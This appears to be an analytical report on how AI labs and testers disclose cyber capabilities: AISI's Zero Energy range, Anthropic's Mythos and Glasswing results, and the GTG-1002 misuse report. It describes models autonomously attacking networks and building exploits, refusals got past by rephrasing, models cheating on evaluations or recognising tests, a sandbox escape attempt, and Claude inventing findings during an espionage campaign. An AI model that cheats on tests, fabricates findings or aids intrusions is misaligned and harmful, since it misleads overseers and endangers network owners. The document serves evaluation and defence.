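AISI published a fuller test report on 1 December 2026. Its new range, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that earlier AISI ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had none. AISI spent five months building the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

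The network had separate Windows systems for office work, management and research. The model started with no login details on a Linux machine that could reach the network. Its only instruction was to recover the stored fingerprint of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the research systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had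 not seen in its earlier ranges.

AISI also disclosed that a badly configured router had let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore measured what the models could do once an attacker had gained access to the network, and it provides much weaker evidence about whether they could have gained that access themselves. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

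The result still matters despite the mistake, because criminals often get a foothold by stealing a password or tricking an employee, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. But a reader who didn't know about the router would have drawn a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. AISI gave outsiders enough information to correct the mistake themselves.

### What a usable report contains

The table sets out the conditions that a reader needs in order to interpret a score, and how the three tests handled them.

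| Condition | Zero Energy | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Take control of research systems in a company network | Attack V8 through 41 known flaws | Attack programs, V8 and Linux through 898 known flaws |
| Help given | Network access, plus the accidental route inside | Description and patch | Description and an input that triggers the flaw; no patch |
| Limits | Median successful run of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra | 300 rounds of thinking and tool use | Two hours |
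| Attempts | 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra | Three per flaw, with the best results combined | One per task |
| Safeguards | Off | Public models tested through their general interfaces | Off |
| Defences | Automated protection, but nobody responding to alarms | V8's normal protections | Off in the main test, on in the repeat |
| Proof of success | The administrator's password fingerprint | Secret values checked by a program | A secret, plus an AI judge that checks which flaw the model used |
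| Source | Help Net Security | Lee and Brumley | Wang and colleagues |

The number of attempts affects both a model's score and how certain that score is. An attacker who can try repeatedly cares about the best result, while a security team that wants a reliable tool cares about the average. Mythos typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it exploited in ExploitBench, so a single attempt would have produced a lower score. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 78%. Mythos's three successes in 10 runs on The Last Ones are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

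Tools can change a score without any change in the model. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory on 13 flaws without automated reminders to keep going and submit partial work, and on 22 with them. The same reminders cut the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 16 to 8. Internet access can matter as well. AISI kept it off for Zero Energy but, according to OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations, has turned it on in other tests so that agents could find their own tools.

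A human baseline, such as the 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones, gives most readers a better sense of scale than "32 steps" does. For tests in which a model looks for new flaws, the report should also give the number of false alarms, which made up most of Mythos's findings in curl. Simpler graders can also reject valid findings, and *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a set of 344 bug-hunting tasks, uses a grading method that recovers them.

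Test scores are often easiest to interpret when two come from the same test under the same conditions. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, removed material about cyber attacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download. Its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), so its failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored only 33%. Because Moonshot published the scores from before and after filtering, other labs can see that filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, but not nearly enough on its own. The removed skill may also return, because people who download the model can train it further.

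### What the labs' own documents add

Outside tests with the safeguards off measure what a model can do, but they don't show how much of that ability a customer can use. In ExploitGym, when the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on and used ordinary prompts, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts. A determined attacker would instead try "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

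This is a large improvement, but the reader also needs to know how many times an attacker can try. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would get through at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. A refusal rate is therefore one part of the evidence about safeguards, and a lab should also publish how quickly it catches people who keep trying.

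Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes its good behaviour there weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. The effect on tests of raw ability is less clear, but if the model held back in Zero Energy, it still succeeded.

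OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk when it launched the model in mid-November. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and published its results on 1 December, saying they supported the rating. So for about two weeks people could use the model but couldn't read the most informative outside test of it. It would have been better to publish the results on launch day, though AISI may have needed the time to check its work.

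No widely used standard requires labs to report all of these conditions for cyber tests. The closest is STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues (2025) wrote for chemical and biological tests. It covers how testers built and graded the test, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, and how humans performed. Most of it would apply to cyber tests, though it would need an extra item on active defenders. Outside ratings also give labs some reason to report more. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of summer 2025 and gave none of them better than a C+. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as cyber-terrorism. But the overall grade covers much more than transparency, so a lab could improve it without publishing more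 about its cyber tests.

### What even a good report misses

Critics of cyber evaluations argue that they are too unlike real attacks to show how dangerous a model is. Some of the differences make models look more capable than they would be in practice. In AISI's simulation, nobody was defending Zero Energy, one Windows protection had been switched off because it didn't work well there, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The NCSC's Peter Haigh warned that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Undetected cheating can also raise a model's score, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

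Other differences make models look less capable. AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results, and it didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying the models' abilities "likely exceed" what it reported. Many real networks are also larger and messier than Zero Energy, with old machines that nobody has patched for years. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

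These errors don't cancel out neatly, and outsiders can't calculate a probability of disaster from the test results. But a well-documented success shows that the model can do at least that much under the same conditions. A failure is much less informative, because the tester may have used poor tools or stopped too soon. The capability shown in Zero Energy is already high enough for a company to act on when deciding how quickly to patch. The NCSC told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

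Deciding whether a model is safe to release is harder. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that testing before release is of limited use if outside evaluators can't verify that the model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them. This is a fair criticism of the testing system but a poor reason to publish less, since readers who see neither the test nor its conditions are even less able to judge the model's safety.

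### Which details help attackers

The main objection to detailed results is that they show attackers which model to use. This objection is weak for models on public sale, because criminals can compare them themselves and academics will publish a ranking anyway, as Lee and Brumley did for eight public models. Thieves and foreign intelligence services can learn from a high score that an unreleased model is worth stealing. But they can already guess that a leading lab's newest model is good at hacking, and the score is more useful to defenders as a warning than it is to thieves.

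Costs and running times are a little easier to misuse, because criminals can use them to judge whether they can afford an attack. But AISI's $168 figure is for a model with its safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't buy. Companies can also learn from the figure that they can no longer rely on being too small to be worth an expert's time. Haigh expects downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027, and companies have to budget for that now.

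The stronger version of the objection is that rivals can use published tests to train their own models. If a benchmark is graded automatically, a developer can let a model attempt the tasks thousands of times and reward whatever works. *SEC-bench Pro* expects its findings to benefit research on training security agents as well as evaluating them. Lee and Brumley published all of their code and test environments, which other researchers need to repeat the work, but a lab that wants a better hacking model can use them too. Public tasks also become less useful as tests once models train on them. Testers can reduce both problems by publishing a sample of old, patched flaws, keeping a fresh set private, and reporting the scores on each.

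Transcripts of successful attacks carry the most risk. They may contain working exploits, and a weaker model can learn from them step by step. They may also reveal zero-days, because models don't always stay on the assigned task. The *SEC-bench Pro* runs found three vulnerabilities and earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. Lee and Brumley released the transcripts for the public models, which had almost never completed an attack. The Mythos transcripts contain complete attacks on 18 flaws. A lab with similar material should check it for unpatched flaws and remove the working code before publishing it.

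## What did Anthropic's partial disclosure of Mythos Preview show?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic started Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale. The project gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic kept thousands of the model's discoveries secret, so outsiders had to judge the model by the handful it described in full.

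### What Anthropic published and what it held back

Most of the evidence came in a technical post on the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The post describes how the team put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and a final copy filtered out reports that were wrong or trivial.

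The post described three new flaws in detail. The oldest, at 27 years, let an attacker crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg would probably be hard to exploit. The most serious had been in FreeBSD, another operating system, for 17 years. It let anyone on the internet take full control of a server running FreeBSD's file-sharing service, and Mythos wrote the exploit without human help. Carlini and colleagues also explained exploits for older Linux flaws, which they considered safe to publish because the patches had been out for more than a year. The post included some costs and failures as well. For example, a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, and Mythos found many memory flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely but couldn't build a working remote attack from any of them.

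Anthropic withheld the details of the more than 99% of flaws that had no patch yet, to avoid giving attackers a list of open targets. The withheld details included exploits for every major browser. Anthropic published hashes of 15 of the secret documents and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues themselves acknowledged that, until then, a hash proves only that Anthropic has some file, which could be empty. In July the post still showed only hashes. The deadline for a flaw reported on launch day was 20 August.

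Some of the published results are easy to misread without their caveats. Mythos turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model did so twice in several hundred attempts. But those flaws already had patches, and the test set-up left out the browser's sandbox, so the exploits would not have taken over an ordinary copy of Firefox by themselves. The post also described engineers with no security training who asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. It didn't give the number of engineers or compare them with people using other tools, so the anecdote doesn't measure how much Mythos helped them.

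### The missing false-alarm rate

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and David Lie, called the published evidence a "highlight reel". Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often Mythos had flagged sound code as vulnerable. Anthropic had not reported this, though it had said that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports they reviewed. Tests of similar models had shown that a model can catch nearly every real bug and also invent plausible ones in correct code. If Mythos did that, many skilled people would still have to sort through its output.

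Schneier and Lie also warned that models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source programs. Mythos might therefore miss flaws in medical devices or industrial control systems, while an attacker with specialist knowledge could use it to find them. They also objected that one private company was deciding whose software got defended first, while people who depended on a hospital or a power grid had no say. They asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for outside researchers.

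They did not ask Anthropic to publish unpatched flaws. Their essay describes the launch as much the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers had long wanted. The disagreement was about statistics and access. Widening access carries a security risk, but publishing a false-alarm rate adds almost none because it doesn't tell an attacker where any flaw is. Anthropic presumably had a preliminary rate, because people had already reviewed 198 reports.

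The examples Anthropic published could overstate Mythos Preview's average result and understate its best. Anthropic chose its most interesting cases, so they were probably better than the typical finding, which supports the "highlight reel" complaint. But it could choose only from flaws that already had patches, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that the new exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones.

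### Could smaller models do the same?

Aisle, the company whose researcher had reported curl's password flaw, tested the published examples on much cheaper models within two days of the launch. Aisle sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the company isolated the faulty function from FreeBSD, explained what it did and which values came from the network, and asked eight models to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that models process.

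The OpenBSD flaw was harder because it depends on a number so large that the computer gets a comparison wrong. One of the eight models worked out the whole chain, and another worked out most of it. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code "robust".

Aisle also asked the cheap models how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. The full attack took more than 1,000 bytes, and the flaw left room for about 300. Mythos had solved this by splitting the attack over several network requests. None of the cheap models suggested that. Some suggested shorter attacks that might have worked, but nobody ran them.

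Recognising a flaw in the right 50 lines of code is much easier than finding those lines. Fort conceded this, and called the results an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. False alarms explain a lot of the difference. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, and a model always recognises the faulty one but also flags 10% of the others. Someone then has to check about 100 false alarms to find the real flaw. When a reader challenged Aisle to try the patched FreeBSD function, the models raised false alarms far more often than that. In 13 of 19 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there, and only one model was right every time.

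Aisle answered part of the criticism with a follow-up, *System Over Model*, which describes a scanner that works through a whole codebase without hand-picked extracts. Using small models, the scanner again found the FreeBSD flaw. In *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent tester, clearbluejar, ran the scanner over about 50 files with two freely downloadable models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but among so many false positives that someone who didn't already know the answer could easily have overlooked it. Aisle's own discoveries are better evidence, since nobody could tell the system what to look for. By its own count, Aisle found three FreeBSD flaws in the spring, the same number as Anthropic.

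So the ability to spot many of these flaws was already widespread in April, but the ability to search a large program with few false alarms and then build a difficult exploit was rarer. If Aisle is right that the first ability was widespread, the flaws Anthropic was keeping secret were easier for others to find than they seemed, which is a reason to patch them sooner.

### The May figures

Anthropic published its promised report, the *Project Glasswing* (2026) update, on 22 May, halfway to the deadline. The company said it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. The table tracks those the model rated high or critical.

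| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people, mostly at six outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

These figures largely resolve the question about false alarms. Fewer than one in ten of the assessed findings was wrong, which is much better than the cheap models did on FreeBSD. Anthropic later reported that 94.2% of 6,376 reviewed findings of all severities were valid. But Anthropic didn't say that the assessed findings were a random sample, and according to its April post, it sent the most severe ones to the human reviewers. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that "true positives" include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely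 to fix.

The rate also does not apply to every report that maintainers receive. In April Anthropic said that contractors checked each report by hand before it went out. By 22 May it had sent 1,129 unchecked reports because, it said, maintainers had asked for them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports were unchecked.

The severity ratings held up less well than the April post suggested. People confirmed only 69% of the valid flaws in the table as high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still, according to a later VulnCheck analysis of the dashboard, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Among published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. These samples differ from the 198 reports in April, and maintainers may play down flaws in their own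 software. Even so, a reader who took "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" literally in April should have reduced the number by at least a third.

None of the figures shows how many flaws Mythos misses, but the curl case suggests that it misses some. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reported on 11 May that a Mythos scan had led to one confirmed flaw. Three days later, Aisle's researcher reported the password mix-up. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes the flaws fixed in June to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan. Longer or repeated scans might have found more, but a Mythos scan that finds nothing doesn't show that the code has no flaws.

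Statistics could not resolve the complaint about who gets defended first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, from more than 15 countries and neglected fields such as power, water and healthcare. The expansion addressed some of the gaps Schneier and Lie had pointed out, but Anthropic still chose the members.

### Why had maintainers patched so few?

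Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was unimpressed by the May figures because almost none of the flaws had been patched, the data looked "fishy" to him, and Anthropic was still asking people to trust it. Anthropic had said there were so few patches because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle.

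The later numbers suggest that the third explanation matters most. As of 22 May, Anthropic counted 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches. By 2 November there were 629 patches. Even if all 629 had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of the May flaws would still have had no known patch, more than two months after their 90 days ran out. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports and removed them from the total.

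Companies with paid engineers patched vulnerabilities much faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool, which uses a weaker model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. So the small number of patches in open-source software is poor evidence that the findings were bad.

Garrity was suspicious for a different reason. In late August Anthropic's ledger listed 245 findings as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421 patches. The mismatch is a fair criticism of Anthropic's record-keeping. But the withdrawals prove less than Garrity suggests, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and issues a new hash. Garrity's most useful discovery was that 18 of the published flaws already had patches when Anthropic reported them. Someone else had evidently found these flaws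 while Anthropic's findings waited in its queue.

### What partners and testers saw

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, supplied the strongest outside evidence because it let people look at actual bugs. It normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months after a fix, but it opened 12 early for *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) so that readers could judge their quality. Mythos had found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. More than 100 people contributed code to fix the bugs and ship the fixes.

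Mozilla gives a high rating to memory errors that might be exploitable, usually without building an exploit to check, so the rating doesn't mean that an attacker could take over Firefox. Most real attacks would need several such bugs. In the logs, Mythos also repeatedly tried and failed to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed with a design change after years of bug reports.

Anthropic's update compared the 271 bugs with those its older Opus 4.6 model found in Firefox 148, which were less than a tenth as many. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the better model from that of the better tools Mozilla built between the two releases, so it makes the model look responsible for the whole increase. Mozilla's new system runs many copies of a model, tests their findings and removes duplicates, and Mozilla says it found an impressive number of flaws with Opus 4.6 too.

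Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic infrastructure, tried Mythos on more than 50 of its code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs, which supports Aisle's position. But those models tended to stop there, while Mythos combined minor bugs into one serious attack and wrote code to prove that it worked. The proof also made it quicker to sort real findings from speculation. Anthropic's update says that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, with a false-alarm rate that Cloudflare's team considers better than that of human testers, but Cloudflare's own post gives neither figure.

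Cloudflare also noticed that its copy of Mythos, which lacked the safeguards of public models, sometimes refused legitimate security work and then agreed when someone rephrased the request. Anthropic's launch post had not dwelt on this inconsistency, which matters to anyone planning to rely on the model itself to refuse attackers' requests.

The British government's testers reached a similar overall view. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up when cyber performance was already improving quickly, while Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stressed that it couldn't reliably attack hardened networks by itself. The model also ranked first on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though Anthropic had supported the development of both. In June Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos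 found vulnerabilities better than other models. That's close to right for simple flaws in code that someone has already singled out, but it's wrong for building exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploit-building had worried Anthropic most.

### Evidence that arrives after the next model

Anthropic argues that the public record will always understate the model's abilities. It keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch, so published flaws are a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. The argument is sound, and the lag was longer than a model generation. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, to its partners on 9 June, 63 days after Mythos Preview's launch. A flaw reported on launch day could have stayed secret for another four weeks.

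The need to keep flaws secret is a weaker excuse for withholding totals, which don't expose any particular flaw. That excuse also has to expire at some point, or missing evidence could never count against the lab. The public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by November, makes it possible to check Anthropic's claims. Each hash covers the original severity ratings and technical details, so Anthropic can't quietly revise either. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

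Anthropic has published a good deal this way since May, but not always in the form it promised. The May update described a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that let Mythos forge the certificate of a bank's website. Anthropic said it would publish a full technical analysis in the coming weeks. By November the dashboard listed the flaw, and wolfSSL had published its own account of how Mythos helped harden the library, which already went through heavy automated testing. Some dashboard entries are much less detailed than the April case studies. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, the entry for another flaw in the same library, says that the model found the flaw by reading the code and that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program.

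Access to the models widened faster than this evidence came out. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said the model's safeguards would stop everyday users from hacking infrastructure. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the order gave no details, but that the government apparently believed it knew of a bypass. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide about two weeks later, after working with the government, according to Fortune (2026). Evidence about the safeguards would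 have been far more useful for judging Fable 5's release than another list of old flaws.

### What the partial disclosure achieved

The April launch worked as a warning. Cloudflare reported in May that more than one security team was trying to install patches within two hours of a flaw's publication. Cloudflare thought this was partly a mistake, because teams that skip testing can break things, but the teams had clearly taken the danger seriously. Maintainers and partners also fixed hundreds of flaws before most people learned of them. Full publication in April would have made that much harder.

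Anthropic described only a few flaws, but they gave outsiders enough detail to start testing its claims almost at once. Aisle could challenge the FreeBSD example because it had the function, the mechanism and the exploit method. Nobody could do the same with a flaw disclosed only as a hash, so outsiders were least able to check the hardest exploits, which were Anthropic's main reason for restricting the model.

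Some doubt was unavoidable for that reason, but the 45 days of argument about false alarms could have been avoided. In April Anthropic could have published how many findings its reviewers had checked and how many they had rejected, with a warning that the sample was small. It could also have asked the reviewers to check a random sample that included findings the model rated low. That would have taken some of their time away from urgent flaws, but it would not have helped attackers.

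## What should a lab publish when attackers use its model?

When an attacker uses a commercial AI model, the lab can see the prompts and the account, and the victim can see what reached its own network, but neither sees the whole attack. A lab's report can help other organisations find the same attacker only if it contains something they can search for. Anthropic published long reports on misuse in November 2025 and September 2026, and only the second gave readers much to search for.

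### The GTG-1002 report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on 13 November 2025, described a spying operation that the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to ordinary security-testing tools. Claude looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

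Anthropic estimated that people did 10 to 20% of the work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but it didn't explain what it was counting. In one of the report's two examples, Claude works for one to four hours and a person spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and the review takes 5 to 20 minutes. If the longer reviews go with the longer tasks, people did only about 3 to 5% of the work by time, so Anthropic was probably measuring something other than time. The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the software that connected Claude to its tools. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built this software and that it was the hardest part.

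Anthropic's Logan Graham soon gave Congress a broader version of the figure, saying at a December hearing that the group automated 80 to 90% of "the work that previously required humans to do" (recorded in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said complex attacks could now happen with "little to no human interaction". Yet Anthropic had reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its results.

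### What defenders couldn't do with it

The report contained no indicators of compromise. Suppose the security team at a chemical company read it in November and wanted to know whether the group had been in its network. If the report had given the address of a server the attackers used, the team could have searched its September connection logs for it. A file hash would have let the team look for the attackers' programs on its machines. Instead, it had a description of intruders who scanned for weaknesses and reused stolen passwords, which fits many intrusions.

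Anthropic had notified affected organisations "as appropriate". But it could see only what passed through Claude, and the group may have attacked other organisations from the same servers without using Claude. Anthropic also had evidence that the group had handed its continuing access to other teams. So a victim Anthropic didn't know about could still have had intruders in its network when the report came out.

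Outsiders couldn't check who was behind the campaign either. Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched Chinese intelligence priorities. The group also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The office hours are weak evidence because any group could keep the same schedule. The overlap in servers is much stronger evidence, and other firms could have tested it if Anthropic had published the servers' addresses.

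Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report held no actionable intelligence because the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being called out over this. If existing security products catch the attack, defenders lose less without the indicators. But a company that can detect the next attempt may still not know whether somebody got in two months ago.

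Djnn, an offensive security specialist quoted in The Stack, gave a longer list of omissions. A threat report normally gives domain names, file hashes, the attackers' tools, the dates and origins of any phishing emails, a mapping to known techniques, and advice. Djnn argued that its main purpose is to help others find the attack on their own networks, which the November report mostly failed to do. However, the omissions don't fully support djnn's verdict that the report "smells like bullshit", since missing indicators make a claim hard to check but don't show that it is false.

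Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had actually sped up, where it had failed and how often people had stepped in. This was the better criticism, because it concerned the report's main claim and publishing a list of server addresses wouldn't have answered it.

Other critics doubted that a model could do such work at all. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why attackers should get so much more cooperation from a model than everyone else. That doubt looks weaker now, because a year later OpenAI's newest models took over AISI's hardest simulated network unaided. But it was reasonable in 2025, and Anthropic had published nothing that would let Tentler settle it.

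### Reasons for holding details back

Klein said Anthropic was sharing its indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but that this was "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Anthropic (2025) had already reported passing indicators from an earlier case to the authorities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says only that the company shares its findings "when relevant", and CyberScoop's article gives no reason for the November decision not to publish the indicators, so any explanation of it is an inference.

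Anthropic may have wanted to protect the victims. That would be a good reason to leave out their names, but a weaker reason to leave out the attackers' addresses, unless an attacker was working from a victim's machine. Some of the data thieves in Anthropic's later report, for instance, stored stolen material in their victims' own cloud accounts.

A continuing investigation is a better reason to withhold addresses. Attackers can learn from published addresses which of their servers investigators have found, and GTG-1002 may still have had access to some networks in November. But the group already knew that Anthropic had banned its accounts, and the reason weakens with time. When Anthropic published more about the group nearly seven months later, it still gave no addresses.

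A lab can justify withholding its detection rules, and perhaps the prompts, which Easterly had wanted to see, because publishing them could show attackers how to avoid notice. That risk is a weak reason to withhold a file hash, which other companies would use to search their own computers for matching files.

Finally, imitators can learn from a report. mbgsec (2025) complained that Anthropic had given capable hackers a blueprint while giving defenders no indicators, code or network captures. Those hackers probably learned little from it, since researchers at New York University had built a similar system earlier that year, according to CyberScoop. But worry about imitators can't explain what Anthropic withheld, because an imitator wants the general method, which Anthropic published, and has no use for another group's server addresses.

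Anthropic's September 2026 report covers scientists who used Claude for biological research that could also serve weapons programmes. Anthropic said it withheld their countries and institutions because identifying them could endanger them, and because it wasn't claiming that they meant harm. In a case of dating-app fraud, it published details only of infrastructure it believed the operators controlled, and sent details specific to the app stores directly to Apple and Google. A lab could apply the same rules to hacking cases.

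### Patterns from 832 banned accounts

A lab can also publish statistics, which expose no individual victim or investigation. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques to ATT&CK, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each technique has a number, so security teams can look up how to detect it and compare reports from different companies. Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact.

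Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. 69% wanted help developing tools, mainly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second.

That rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map, so the sample may not represent all misuse, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they don't report the total number of banned accounts, and a selected sample can't show such growth. Their finding that movement inside a network distinguishes the riskiest accounts is probably partly circular, because their scoring gives that activity one of the heaviest weights.

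The ATT&CK catalogue also has no entry for what made GTG-1002 unusual, which is that Claude chained the steps together by itself. The group received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

Still, a mapping is useful to defenders. MITRE has its own entry for the GTG-1002 campaign, which lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. A company can use the list to check whether it would notice, for example, a new hidden administrator account, but not to tell GTG-1002 from any other intruder who does the same things.

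### The September 2026 report

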